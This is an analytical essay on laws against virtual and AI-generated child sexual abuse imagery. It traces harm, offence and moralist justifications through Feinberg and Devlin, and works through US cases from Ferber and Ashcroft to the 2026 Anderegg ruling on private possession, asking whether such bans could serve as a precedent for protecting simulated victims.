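# Laws against computer-generated child abuse imagery as a precedent for banning simulated victims

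## What the bans cover and the reasons offered for them

Many scholars and campaigners now use the term "child sexual abuse material" for images of the sexual abuse of children. Older statutes and rulings use "child pornography", which critics reject because it understates what happened to the child. Making or distributing such images is a crime in most countries. Several countries also criminalize virtual material, meaning images made without any real child, whether drawn, rendered on a computer or produced with an AI model. Some extend the ban to software, games or child-like dolls.

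These wider bans are hard to explain, because a serious crime ordinarily has a victim and the child in a drawing does not exist. Defenders of the bans have argued that the images put real children at risk, that they outrage the public, that they are wrong or corrupting in themselves, and that nobody can reliably tell realistic ones from photographs. Artists, game designers and roboticists already make simulated victims, beings shown or modelled as suffering abuse. If a simulated victim could one day have experiences of its own, lawmakers who wanted to protect it might look to the image bans for a precedent, and the choice among these reasons would affect how well that precedent fits.

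### From photographs to drawings

A photograph or film of abuse exists because somebody hurt a child, and the damage can continue long after it was made. Hessick, in *Refining Child Pornography Law*, a 2016 collection of essays, recounts the case of a woman who used the pseudonym Amy. Her uncle abused her when she was eight and nine and took photographs that later spread across the internet. Their distribution caused her serious emotional harm and meant she needed continuing treatment. As an adult, she sought more than $3 million from Doyle Paroline, who had pleaded guilty to possessing images that included two of her. Thousands of people held the same images, and Amy would presumably have lost just as much had Paroline never seen them. The US Supreme Court still held him responsible for some part of her losses, relying on a common-law rule that treats each person as a cause when many people's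 acts together produce a harm. So even a man who only looks at a photograph does some harm to a particular person, though the harm is visible only in aggregate.

A morphed image is one that somebody has altered so that an identifiable real child appears in it. The original picture may be innocent, in which case nobody abused a child to make the result. The real person in the morphed image can still suffer from its circulation, much as Amy did. The legal scholar Suzanne Ost, cited in Witting's *Child sexual abuse in the digital era* (2020), argues that even an entirely computer-generated image can directly harm a child if it depicts a real one. On that view the technique hardly matters, and a pencil drawing of a named child belongs with the morphed images.

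Nobody suffers in the making of a realistic virtual image, and it shows no identifiable child, but a viewer or a jury could mistake it for a photograph. Witting reserves the word "virtual" for images created entirely by computer, and excludes manipulated and rendered images because they start to some extent from a real image. That line was easier to draw before AI image models. A model's output may copy no single photograph, but the model learned from photographs, perhaps including photographs of real children, and the definition does not settle whether that counts as starting from a real image. Sexual films in which adults play minors raise a similar difficulty, because a viewer may be unable to tell that the performers are adults.

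Britain bans the possession of some drawings and cartoons, the images least connected to any real child. Nobody mistakes them for photographs, and they show no particular child unless the artist has portrayed a real one.

| Kind of image | Did the making hurt a child? | Is a real child identifiable? | Could it pass for a photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or film of abuse | Yes | Often | It is one |
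| Morphed image | Not necessarily | Yes | Often |
| Realistic virtual image | No | No | Yes |
| Drawing or cartoon | No | Not unless the artist portrays a real child | No |

Each row of the table lacks a reason for punishment that applied in the row above. In the last row, a defender of the ban can appeal only to the image's effect on its viewers, other people's feelings about it, or a judgement on the image itself.

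### Harm to others

Most modern arguments about the limits of criminal law begin with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which held that the state may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that, under this principle, the state may stop A from beating B but may not stop A from smashing up his own property, even to spare C the distaste of knowing about it. Nor may the state punish an act merely for being immoral.

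Mill never defined harm, and most writers now start from the definition in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, a four-volume work by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful act. A tennis professional who loses a match suffers a setback but is not harmed, because nobody has wronged him. Feinberg also did not count a setback as harm if the person had freely accepted it.

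Abusing a child in front of a camera clearly meets the definition of harm. American law came to treat images of such abuse as a separate category because of this harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states punish private possession of the images because making them harms the child, although it had earlier protected private possession of obscene material (sexual material that fails a three-part legal test). A fictional child has no interests that anyone could set back, so the harm rationale can apply to virtual material only through harm to someone else, such as a real child whom a viewer later abuses, or one to whom an abuser shows the images to make abuse seem normal.

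Feinberg held that effectively reducing harm to others is a good reason for a criminal law, provided that no other means would work as well without doing more damage to other values. Under this principle, lawmakers can forbid an act that is harmless in a single instance if forbidding it prevents harm overall. Gray (2015), in *Virtual victims?*, defends the British ban along these lines and compares it with a 1953 law against carrying weapons in public, which lets the police act before anybody is hurt. Gray also worries that legal images could gradually change how a culture sees children.

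The comparison with weapons is weaker than it looks, because everybody agrees that a knife can wound, while Gray concedes that there is no empirical evidence that virtual material leads to actual abuse and calls the causal link "fragile". Witting, writing about dolls, describes the rival hypothesis that a substitute might divert some people from abusing real children. If preventing harm is what justifies a ban on drawings, the ban depends on which of these guesses is right, and philosophy can't settle that.

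### The enforcement rationale

Another reason for banning realistic virtual images, whatever their effect on viewers, is that defendants can claim a picture might be computer-generated if prosecutors must prove it shows a real child. The US Congress banned virtual images "indistinguishable" from real ones in the PROTECT Act of 2003, and Gray attributes this mainly to defendants who were escaping punishment with that argument. Witting raises the same concern about images of adults playing minors, because police often never identify the person in an image and prosecutors may then be unable to prove that person's age.

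This argument applies the harm principle indirectly. The virtual image itself injures no one, but if it is legal to own, people who own photographs of abuse can claim that theirs are virtual too. The argument therefore covers only images that could be mistaken for photographs. It gives no reason to ban cartoons, and it would no longer support a ban on realistic images if investigators had a dependable way to tell them from photographs. Its defenders should also admit that such a ban punishes some people for something harmless because others do something harmful that looks the same. Under Feinberg's formula, they would have to show that no less restrictive remedy, such as a change in the rules of evidence, would work.

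### Offence

Feinberg departed from Mill's stated position by accepting that criminal law may also prevent serious offence to others. He set strict limits on this, because people take offence at all sorts of innocent things. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter of his earlier book *Social Philosophy*, he required that almost anybody chosen at random from the nation, whatever their sect or faction, could be expected to react the same way. He also denied protection to people who could avoid the experience without unreasonable effort. His later work weighs how intensely and how widely people feel the offence. *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (Feinberg 1987) counts offences, like harms, only when people have not consented to them.

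Sexual images of children, drawn or photographed, clearly meet the offence principle's test of seriousness, but those kept in private are easy to avoid. Feinberg gives the example of an obscene book on a shelf. People who want to read it will presumably not be offended, and people who leave it shut have no experience to be offended by. A bus passenger who finds a naked stranger sitting near the front cannot avoid the sight so easily. The offence principle would therefore justify a ban on displaying virtual material in the street, and perhaps on sending it to people who never asked for it, but it gives very little support to a law against privately possessing a drawing.

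One could defend the bans by saying that people are outraged simply to know that such drawings exist. In *Offense to Others*, Feinberg poses a dilemma for this defence, which MIT OpenCourseWare sets as a study question. Anyone who wants to punish unwitnessed, harmless acts because their very description offends must either rely on the offence principle or tacitly assume that immorality is itself a ground for punishment. The avoidability test makes the offence principle hard to rely on here. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) adds the practical objection that legal protection from offence can make people quicker to take it. That objection probably has less force here than elsewhere, because revulsion at this material is already close to universal.

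### Wrongs without a victim

Feinberg suspected that legal moralism lay behind such arguments. Its best-known defender was the English judge Patrick Devlin, who argued in a lecture to the British Academy in the late 1950s that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may defend its morality by law just as it defends its government against treason. He thought this gave lawmakers only a provisional right to punish immorality, which liberty and privacy could outweigh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should be tolerated but cruelty to animals should not.

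Devlin's method would easily justify banning virtual material, since he cared about what people commonly believed and how deeply they believed it, not whether it was true. But it would also justify banning anything a society loathes strongly enough. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected Devlin's premise. He agreed that a society needs some shared morality to exist, but argued that it does not follow that the society is identical with its current morality, or that changing that morality destroys the society.

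Later moralists such as Michael Moore have mostly dropped Devlin's relativism and ask whether the act really is wrong. A defender of the ban who follows them has to say what is wrong with possessing a drawing. One possible answer is that it is wrong to take pleasure in the abuse of children, even imaginary ones. Another is that the images corrupt the viewer, and Gray reads the British law as resting partly on this idea. Both answers belong to what one can call the character rationale, but the second is ambiguous. It is an argument about harm if the concern is that the corrupted viewer will go on to abuse a child, and a paternalist one, of the kind Mill and Feinberg rejected and Hart partly accepted, if the concern is that he damages only himself.

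Feinberg's reply to Devlin, which he later expanded in *Harmless Wrongdoing*, the last volume of his series, concedes much to the moralist. Feinberg agrees that the criminal law is thoroughly moral, "a great moral machine" for stamping blame on people. But he argues that the fact that all of the law's proper aims are moral does not make every moral aim proper for the law. He thinks the law should deal only with wrongs that leave somebody with a grievance. He calls evils that wrong no one in particular "free-floating" and, without claiming that any exist, says the law should leave alone any that do.

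Feinberg applies this to motives too. If one man jaywalks to reach the dentist on time and another to keep ogling a woman discreetly, a judge who punishes the ogler more heavily is punishing lust that has no traceable connection to harm. Feinberg thinks that is as illegitimate as making ogling a separate crime. Someone who owns a drawing of child abuse and is no danger to any child seems to be in the ogler's position, however repellent his tastes. Feinberg also doubts that retribution makes sense where there is no victim, because punishment owed for a wrong must be owed to someone.

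The view that the state should not punish harmless immorality was once the winning side in the debate with Patrick Devlin. But Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the stronger case. Even Joel Feinberg, who defended the view, seems to have wavered. According to Wikipedia's *Joel Feinberg*, he conceded at the end of the final volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* that the state might, in rare cases, legitimately punish harmless immorality. Virtual child abuse imagery is an obvious candidate for such an exception, and most people are probably much more confident that it should be illegal than they are in any particular reason why.

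### Showing a victim and making one

All of this assumes that the figure in the image feels nothing. Another case from the same chapter as Feinberg's closed book shows how much depends on that assumption. Feinberg imagines a man who enjoys torturing animals. When the noise distresses his neighbours and his landlady, he moves to the middle of a five-hundred-acre ranch and continues there alone, with animals he owns, where nobody else sees or hears anything.

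Privacy removes the objection to the book, but not to the man's conduct on the ranch, because the animals are in pain whether or not anyone knows. Feinberg prefers to extend the harm principle to animals by recognising a single interest, freedom from cruelly or wantonly inflicted pain. He doesn't need to appeal to public disgust or to the man's character. But this solution depends on how harm is defined. The philosopher Joseph Raz understood harm as damage to a person's autonomy, roughly the ability to choose among worthwhile options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that animals can plainly suffer harm without being autonomous.

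A drawing of a victim feels no pain, however detailed it is, so the artist has not created a victim. A computer simulation of an animal or a child is usually no more than a moving drawing. Some philosophers think that a simulation that reproduced the workings of a nervous system in enough detail would feel what the original feels, while others deny that any program could feel anything. If the first group is right, whoever ran such a simulation would have created a victim. Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for this possibility.

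The image laws concern only depicted victims, which makes them an interesting precedent. Lawmakers and judges have already had to decide whether a simulated victim can be the basis of a crime, in cases where nobody thinks the victim suffers.

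## Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition, the 2002 ruling against the American ban

American judges assess virtual material using two earlier cases about real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookseller who had sold two films to an undercover police officer. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscene performances but convicted him of promoting a sexual performance by a child under sixteen, which New York law made an offence whether or not the material was obscene. Ferber argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, let the state punish him only if the films were obscene.

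The Justices disagreed, because the obscenity test depends on how a work would strike the average person and whether the work as a whole has serious value, and neither shows whether somebody hurt a child to make it. Justice Byron White, who wrote the opinion in New York v. Ferber, quoted a New York assemblyman's remark that a work's literary or artistic worth is "irrelevant to the child".

White found two links between distributing the images and abusing children. An image permanently records the abuse, so circulating it adds to the child's injury, as later happened to Amy. Selling images also gives people a motive to make more. Police could seldom catch the makers, who worked in secret, but sellers had to advertise, so White thought that punishing sellers might be the only practical way to "dry up the market". He compared this with federal limits on selling goods made in breach of labour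 law. He added that if the laws against using children in such films worked perfectly, there would be no films to sell. That is untrue of virtual material, all of which could exist even if nobody ever abused a child.

Two other remarks in the opinion became very important twenty years later. White thought a ban would hardly limit artists, partly because a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger, or simulate it. He also said that depictions that did not show or reproduce a live performance kept their constitutional protection unless they were obscene.

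In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court extended the reasoning to images kept at home, where *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) had protected even obscene material. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (Pepperdine Law Review, 2004), Milstead identifies three reasons: Ohio was protecting victims rather than public morals, punishing owners would shrink the market, and there was evidence that abusers used the images to draw other children into abuse. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), Justice White wrote that Ohio could legitimately try to "destroy a market for the exploitative use of children", though the Justices ordered a new trial for Osborne because the jury had not received proper instructions. Only the third reason could apply to an image with no real child in it, and Milstead notes that nothing in the opinion suggests it would have been enough alone.

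### The 1996 Act

Before 1996, Congress had followed the Supreme Court's rulings on child pornography. After *Ferber* it dropped the requirement that the material be obscene, and after *Osborne* it banned possession. Both changes concerned only real children. Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 without waiting for a ruling, because members feared that computers would soon produce images indistinguishable from photographs.

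*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, quotes the Act's wording. Besides images made with a real minor, "child pornography" now included any sexually explicit image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor", morphed images of an identifiable minor, and anything advertised or distributed in a way that "conveys the impression" that it showed a minor. A minor was anyone under eighteen. A first offender faced up to five years in prison for possession and up to fifteen for distribution. Distributors had a defence if they had used only adult performers and had not marketed the result as showing minors. People charged with possession could not use that defence, but they could escape liability if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

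Congress gave its reasons for the ban in thirteen findings, which appear in full in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1995* (1996). Several repeat the arguments against photographs of real abuse. In others, Congress claimed that abusers use the images to persuade children and to stimulate themselves, and that a computer image has the same effect as a photograph if an unsuspecting viewer cannot tell them apart. In a separate finding on morphed images, it cited the privacy and reputation of the recognisable child.

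In Finding 11, Congress made a different kind of argument: that sexualised images of minors harm all children by encouraging society to see them as sexual objects, and that they undermine parents' efforts at moral education. This is similar to Gray's worry about how a culture sees children, and it is the closest Congress came to a moral case against the images themselves. The Justice Department did not include this among its four arguments to the Supreme Court.

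The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, sued together with the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer of erotic subjects, before any of them had been prosecuted. They said they used only adults but had withheld some of their work for fear of the Act. They challenged the "appears to be" and "conveys the impression" clauses but not the morphing clause. A district court ruled for the government, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed, although four other federal appeals courts had rejected similar challenges.

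### The government's four arguments

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down both challenged clauses. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine Justices, first asked whether virtual material belonged to an existing category of unprotected speech. It was not necessarily obscene, since the Act covered images regardless of their artistic value or whether they offended anyone. Nor did it fall under *Ferber*, because the Court there had looked at how the images were made, not at what they communicated. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002)* quotes Kennedy as saying that the Act prohibited speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Kennedy also argued that *Ferber* could hardly support a law that made simulations criminal, since White had defended the ban on real images partly by pointing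 out that artists could use simulations instead.

The government's lawyers replied that nobody could make convincing virtual images in 1982, so the Court had not needed to consider them. They asked the Justices to apply the same reasoning to the new technology and described four ways in which virtual images might lead to the abuse of real children.

The government also argued that abusers show such images to children to win their compliance. Kennedy answered that the state may punish an adult who gives a child unsuitable material, but may not forbid adults to have something merely because a child might see it. He added that abusers also use cartoons, video games and candy, which nobody proposes to ban. Milstead thinks this answer misses the point, because the precedents Kennedy cited, on telephone sex lines and on books unsuitable for the young, dealt with children who might hear or read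 something bad for them, whereas Congress feared that adults would use the images to help them rape children. Milstead also complains that the majority never explained why the Court had taken the same argument seriously in *Osborne*.

The complaint about *Osborne* seems fair. But a cartoon might lower a child's guard just as well as a realistic picture, a problem for the instrument theory that Milstead partly concedes. If so, the theory supports a ban on drawings as strongly as a ban on photorealistic images, yet the government insisted that the Act did not cover drawings. The theory also supports punishing people who use images in this way, which a legislature can do without restricting anyone else's possession of them.

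Kennedy responded more sharply to the claim that virtual images whet abusers' appetites, which he treated as an attempt to control thought. "The right to think is the beginning of freedom", he wrote, in a passage collected in the University of Virginia's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. Earlier rulings had established that the state cannot ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime, and must show a direct connection between the speech and imminent illegal conduct. The government's lawyers seem to have known that their argument here was weak. In their brief, they admitted that banning speech for its potential to incite crime "ordinarily raises First Amendment concerns", cited the special vulnerability of children, and then said that their other three arguments were enough anyway.

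The Justice Department also claimed that virtual images sustain the market for real ones because collectors trade one for the other. The majority found this implausible. If computer images were as good as photographs, they reasoned, the legal product would drive out the illegal one, because few people would risk prison for abusing a child when a fictional picture would do. This assumes that buyers care only about how an image looks. Some collectors may want a record of real abuse, and legal substitutes would not displace it for them. Neither side had evidence to settle this. Kennedy also gave a firmer answer, which was that *Ferber* let states attack the market because it gave people a financial motive to commit a crime, and making virtual images involves no underlying crime.

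The government's remaining argument concerned enforcement. The Senate report warned that realistic virtual images would give defendants a "built-in reasonable doubt argument". Kennedy replied that the government had turned the First Amendment upside down, writing that "The Government may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech" (University of Virginia excerpts). American courts would rather let some unprotected speech go unpunished than silence protected speech, so the difficulty of telling the two apart counts against the ban.

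The government's lawyers then suggested reading the Act as a rule about the burden of proof, since a defendant could avoid conviction by showing that he had used only adults. Kennedy doubted that the state could make people prove their speech lawful when they face prison if they fail. A defendant who did not make the image may have no idea how it was made. The defence was also too narrow. It did not cover possession, or images made entirely by computer, even if the defendant could prove that no child had been involved. The Justices did not decide whether a complete defence would save such a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child*, a report for members of Congress on bills to replace the Act, describes a complete defence as the only route that the Court explicitly left open.

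### Overbreadth

The plaintiffs could challenge the Act without showing that it had been misapplied to them. People can normally challenge a law only as it applies to their own case, but the Supreme Court relaxes this rule for laws on speech, because people who fear prosecution tend to keep quiet and never go to court. Under the overbreadth doctrine, set out in *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973), judges may strike down an entire law if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the speech the state may punish. The Court called this "strong medicine" and said that judges should use it sparingly.

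Kennedy gave examples of how far the "appears to be" clause might reach. It could cover a picture in a psychology manual or a film about the horrors of sexual abuse. Teenage love affairs have been a theme of art and literature for centuries, and he named *Traffic*, film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*, and *American Beauty*, which had won the Academy Award for Best Picture. A single explicit scene with an adult actor playing a seventeen-year-old could make a whole film illegal, and a jury would not be allowed to consider the film's merit. Obscenity law, by contrast, requires jurors to judge a work as a whole. Kennedy did not decide whether any of these films broke the law, because he thought it was enough that their makers and owners had reason to worry.

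An overbreadth challenge had failed in *Ferber*. White thought that the New York law might catch a few medical or educational works, but that its legitimate reach "dwarfs" those cases. The government made the same argument for the 1996 Act. But the New York law mostly covered records of real abuse. Another clause of the 1996 Act already covered such records, and other federal laws already banned obscenity, so the "appears to be" clause was needed mainly for images that were neither. That left very little that the state could clearly punish to weigh against the films.

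The "conveys the impression" clause had less support among the justices. Congress had made no findings about harm from the way people market images, and the clause criminalized knowingly owning mislabelled material, even if somebody else had written the label and the people in the film were plainly adults. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who would have upheld much of the other clause, voted to strike this one down.

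The morphing clause survived because nobody had challenged it. Kennedy remarked in passing that morphed images are closer than virtual ones to the films in *Ferber*, because they affect the interests of real children. The remark was not part of the ruling, but it fits the reasoning in the rest of the opinion.

### The separate opinions

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. He thought the government's best argument was the difficulty of proving that images were real, and he rejected it only because the government could not name a defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that his images were virtual. He wrote that if technology made the laws against real images unenforceable, the government might well have a compelling interest in restricting some narrow category of lawful speech. AI image models have made convincing images much easier to produce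 than they were in 2002, but Thomas's reasoning would also require evidence that prosecutions had failed.

In her partial dissent in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, O'Connor (2002) agreed with the majority that making virtual material harms no child, and that its connection with later abuse is too weak to put it outside the First Amendment altogether. She also agreed that the Act went too far in covering adults who look young. She disagreed about images made wholly by computer. The state can ban even protected speech if it has a compelling reason and the ban is no wider than it needs to be, and she thought a ban on realistic computer images could pass this test.

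Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have upheld the ban on computer-generated images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from". Cartoons and statues would then fall outside the ban, and the vagueness that troubled the plaintiffs would mostly disappear. She worried that such images could whet molesters' appetites and be used to seduce children, but her "even more serious concern" was that guilty defendants would claim their images were computer-generated. She conceded that perhaps none had yet done so successfully, but wrote that anyone who had seen *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, a 2001 film with computer-generated human characters, could understand the concern. She added that Congress need not wait for harm to occur before legislating against it.

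O'Connor's best point is that every film the majority named used human actors. The plaintiffs, who bore the burden of proof, had not produced a single wholly computer-generated work that showed apparent minors in indecent conduct and had serious value. She would therefore have struck down the clause for young-looking adults and kept it for virtual images. Citing those films does not really answer her objection. Kennedy could still rely on his view that speech is protected if it is neither obscene nor the product of abuse, even if no one can name a valuable work of that type, so he hardly needed the films to defend virtual images.

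Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, thought that ordinary interpretation would have solved the whole problem. He read "sexually explicit conduct" as covering only hard-core depictions, so the Act would not apply to young-looking actors moving under a blanket. He added that the producers of *Traffic* and *American Beauty* evidently had not felt threatened, because they made both films as they did while the Act was in force. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the Act deterred artists, though a studio with lawyers is probably less easily deterred than a painter of nudes. Rehnquist would also have narrowed the "conveys the impression" clause to cover only people who knowingly possessed images of real minors or computer images indistinguishable from them.

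Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia joined O'Connor's argument about virtual images, so with Thomas, four Justices accepted that the problem of proof could in principle justify some kind of ban. No Justice argued that virtual material could be banned because it is wicked. Milstead raises the possibility that it is "an evil unto itself" and notes that the Justices did not consider it. Kennedy had in effect ruled out that argument for anything short of obscenity, saying that the state may not prohibit speech because it "concerns subjects offending our sensibilities".

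### A ruling that depends on facts

Most of the ruling follows from Kennedy's factual claim that virtual imagery "creates no victims by its production." If he had believed that making it hurt someone, he would have had no reason to distinguish *Ferber*, where the Court allowed a ban even on works of serious value. The claim was nearly self-evident in 2002, because the Justices were thinking of drawings, adult actors and images created from scratch on a computer. It is less obvious for images from a model trained on photographs of real abuse, which nobody had asked the Court about.

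The majority also judged that any harm from a virtual image, once made, depended on later crimes by other people, and that the government had not shown how likely those crimes were. Milstead infers that better findings might one day establish a sufficient causal link, and suggests using them under *Dennis v. United States* (1951), a case about Communists who advocated overthrowing the government. There the Court let the gravity of a feared evil make up for its improbability. Few evils are graver than the rape of a child, so a modest increase in risk might be enough.

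Even if studies of offenders show a modest increase in the risk of abuse, the legal opening may be narrower than Milstead hopes. The majority followed *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which requires a direct connection with imminent crime. Proof that people who view virtual material are somewhat more likely to abuse a child over the next ten years would be strong evidence under the *Dennis* approach. But it would not show that any particular image was about to cause a crime, so a court applying *Brandenburg* could accept the findings and strike down the ban again.

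## United States v. Anderegg and obscene images kept at home

Congress responded to *Ashcroft* the following year with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One part of it banned images "indistinguishable" from photographs, which dealt with the problem of proof. Kennedy had also written that the 1996 Act had no link to the "affront to community standards" on which obscenity law depends, so Congress added one in another part of the 2003 law, now section 1466A of the federal criminal code.

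In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, an appeals-court ruling on AI-generated images, Judge John Z. Lee (2026) had to decide how far that section can reach. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints the ruling in full. The provisions at issue apply to "a visual depiction of any kind" that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. They cover computer-generated pictures, and prosecutors have used them against cartoons. Under the section, the minor need not exist.

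This gave the law a different basis from the 1996 Act, which had relied on the danger to real children. Prosecutors don't have to show that an obscene image is dangerous, because the Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, whether or not the image shows a real person.

### Obscenity and community standards

Since *Miller v. California* (1973), a work has counted as obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to the "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex. The work must show or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the law specifically defines. And the work as a whole must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

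As White had pointed out in *Ferber*, the obscenity test does not depend on whether anyone suffered. Jurors might find a drawing obscene even if it depicts no real person, and might decide that films of real children are not obscene, as Ferber's jury did. Hyde explains in *Prosecuting the Simulacrum*, a post on North Carolina criminal law, that to prove a child pornography charge, the state must show that the material depicts actual minors, but not that it is patently offensive or appeals to prurient interest. To prove an obscenity charge, the state must show patent offensiveness and prurient appeal, but not that the minors are real.

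*Constitutionality of Sexually Oriented Speech* (2022), a survey of American case law, quotes a standard legal dictionary that defines obscenity as being "morally abhorrent or socially taboo", which is the language of the offence and character rationales. Pfefferkorn also notes, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, that obscene virtual material loses its protection for different reasons than images of real children do.

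Some defenders of obscenity law are open about its moral purpose. In *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Candeub (2026) argues that widespread obscenity discourages marriage and leaves people "more debased and corrupt". His argument is about pornography in general and resembles Patrick Devlin's.

The *Miller* test also addresses much of Kennedy's concern about artists. A film of *Romeo and Juliet* has serious value as a whole, so section 1466A's obscenity provisions don't cover it, however young the actors look.

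Defendants have nonetheless argued that a crime against a fictional child makes no sense. A jury convicted Eddie Seaton of receiving obscene anime images under section 1466A, and of possessing child pornography under a separate law. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), he argued before the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit that section 1466A was unconstitutional as applied to him because the drawings showed no real children. The judges answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. They cited *United States v. Buie* (2019), in which the same court had refused to strike down the section's ban on possession.

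Buie had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the law itself rather than just its use in one case. The failure of that challenge left room for a narrower claim that the government may not apply the ban to someone who keeps the images at home.

### Stanley v. Georgia

That claim comes from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a case about adult films. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and a Georgia court convicted him of possessing them. The state argued that it had a right to protect his mind from the effects of obscenity. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and threw out the conviction, holding that the books and films a man chooses when "sitting alone in his own house" are not the state's concern.

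The ruling did not make obscenity protected speech. The Justices confirmed that states have broad power to regulate it, except for "mere possession" in the home. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, the Court explained that the right to view such material in private comes from privacy and freedom of thought, and does not depend on whether the Constitution protects obscenity itself.

Feinberg's example of the closed book supports much the same conclusion, but his reason was that people can easily avoid the book, whereas the Justices were worried about a government that tries to control what people think. In *Stanley*, they directly rejected one version of the character rationale, the paternalist claim that the state may punish a man for corrupting himself. They said much less about harm to other people. In a footnote, they allowed that there might be compelling reasons to override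 the right for certain materials, and in *Osborne* the Court accepted the protection of abused children as such a reason.

Later rulings kept the right narrow. The Supreme Court held in the early 1970s that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to buy it, import it for private use or carry it across state lines. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied the same distinction, saying that *Stanley* "did not prohibit the government from regulating the channels of commerce". It did not address mere possession. The result is odd because almost anyone who owns obscene material must have acquired it from somewhere else.

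### The charges against Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta, which owns Instagram, reported that a user had sent sexual images of children that appeared to be computer-generated to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government alleges that he had made hundreds of such images with Stable Diffusion, an AI image model. Pathway's *Ruling gives AI-generated child porn a constitutional loophole* (2026) reports that he was 42 when prosecutors charged him in May 2024.

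He faced charges of producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under sixteen, and possessing them. Lee lists all four charges under section 1466A, but Pfefferkorn (2025) says in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that the transfer charge falls under a different law. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.) None of the allegations had gone to trial, and the appeals judges accepted them as true only to decide whether the possession charge could proceed.

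The government conceded that the images do not depict an actual child and that nobody can link them to one. This makes the case an unusually clear test of whether obscenity alone can make possession a crime. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, observes that most of the other federal prosecutions she had seen over AI-generated material involved altered pictures of real children. In those cases, a prosecutor can point to someone whose reputation or privacy has suffered.

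In February 2025 the district judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession count and kept the other three. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. On 25 August 2026 a three-judge panel unanimously upheld the dismissal.

### Why the possession charge failed

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply. Section 1466A requires some connection with interstate or foreign commerce, and prosecutors planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed a state or national border and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. They said he was being punished for using commerce to obtain the images, which *Stanley* does not protect.

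Lee was not persuaded. Congress can generally make something a crime only under one of its listed powers, such as the power over interstate commerce, and requirements of this type exist to establish that power. They have little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. The film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government's lawyers also admitted at the hearing that for this count they would rely entirely on what Anderegg kept in his home. The district judge had written that if a connection to interstate commerce were enough, "Stanley would be a dead letter", and Pfefferkorn had made the same objection a year earlier.

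The government next argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. It cited *United States v. Williams* (2008), where the Supreme Court said that the government may not criminalize mere possession of "obscene material involving adults". Lee read this as a loose restatement of the difference between *Stanley* and *Osborne*. He reasoned that the *Stanley* Justices had based their decision on where the films were, not on what they showed. That reading of *Stanley* seems right, but nobody in 1969 had asked the Justices about children, and *Osborne* later showed that content can matter a great deal.

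The harder question was whether the law should treat obscene virtual images like other obscenity or like photographs of abuse. If it treats them like the photographs, *Osborne* allows the state to punish possession even at home. But the victims in *Osborne* were the children in the pictures, and Anderegg's pictures showed no real children. So the government relied on the *Stanley* footnote and argued that protecting other children was a compelling reason to override the right to possess obscenity at home.

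The government gave the same four reasons that Kennedy had rejected in *Ashcroft*, with one small addition, that police would waste time looking for children who do not exist. Kennedy had left open the possibility that the government could justify a ban by showing a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. Lee found that the government's 2025 brief repeated the claims in its earlier one about abusers using images to groom children. He also looked at some of the research himself and found it inconclusive. The panel therefore held section 1466A's possession offence unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg.

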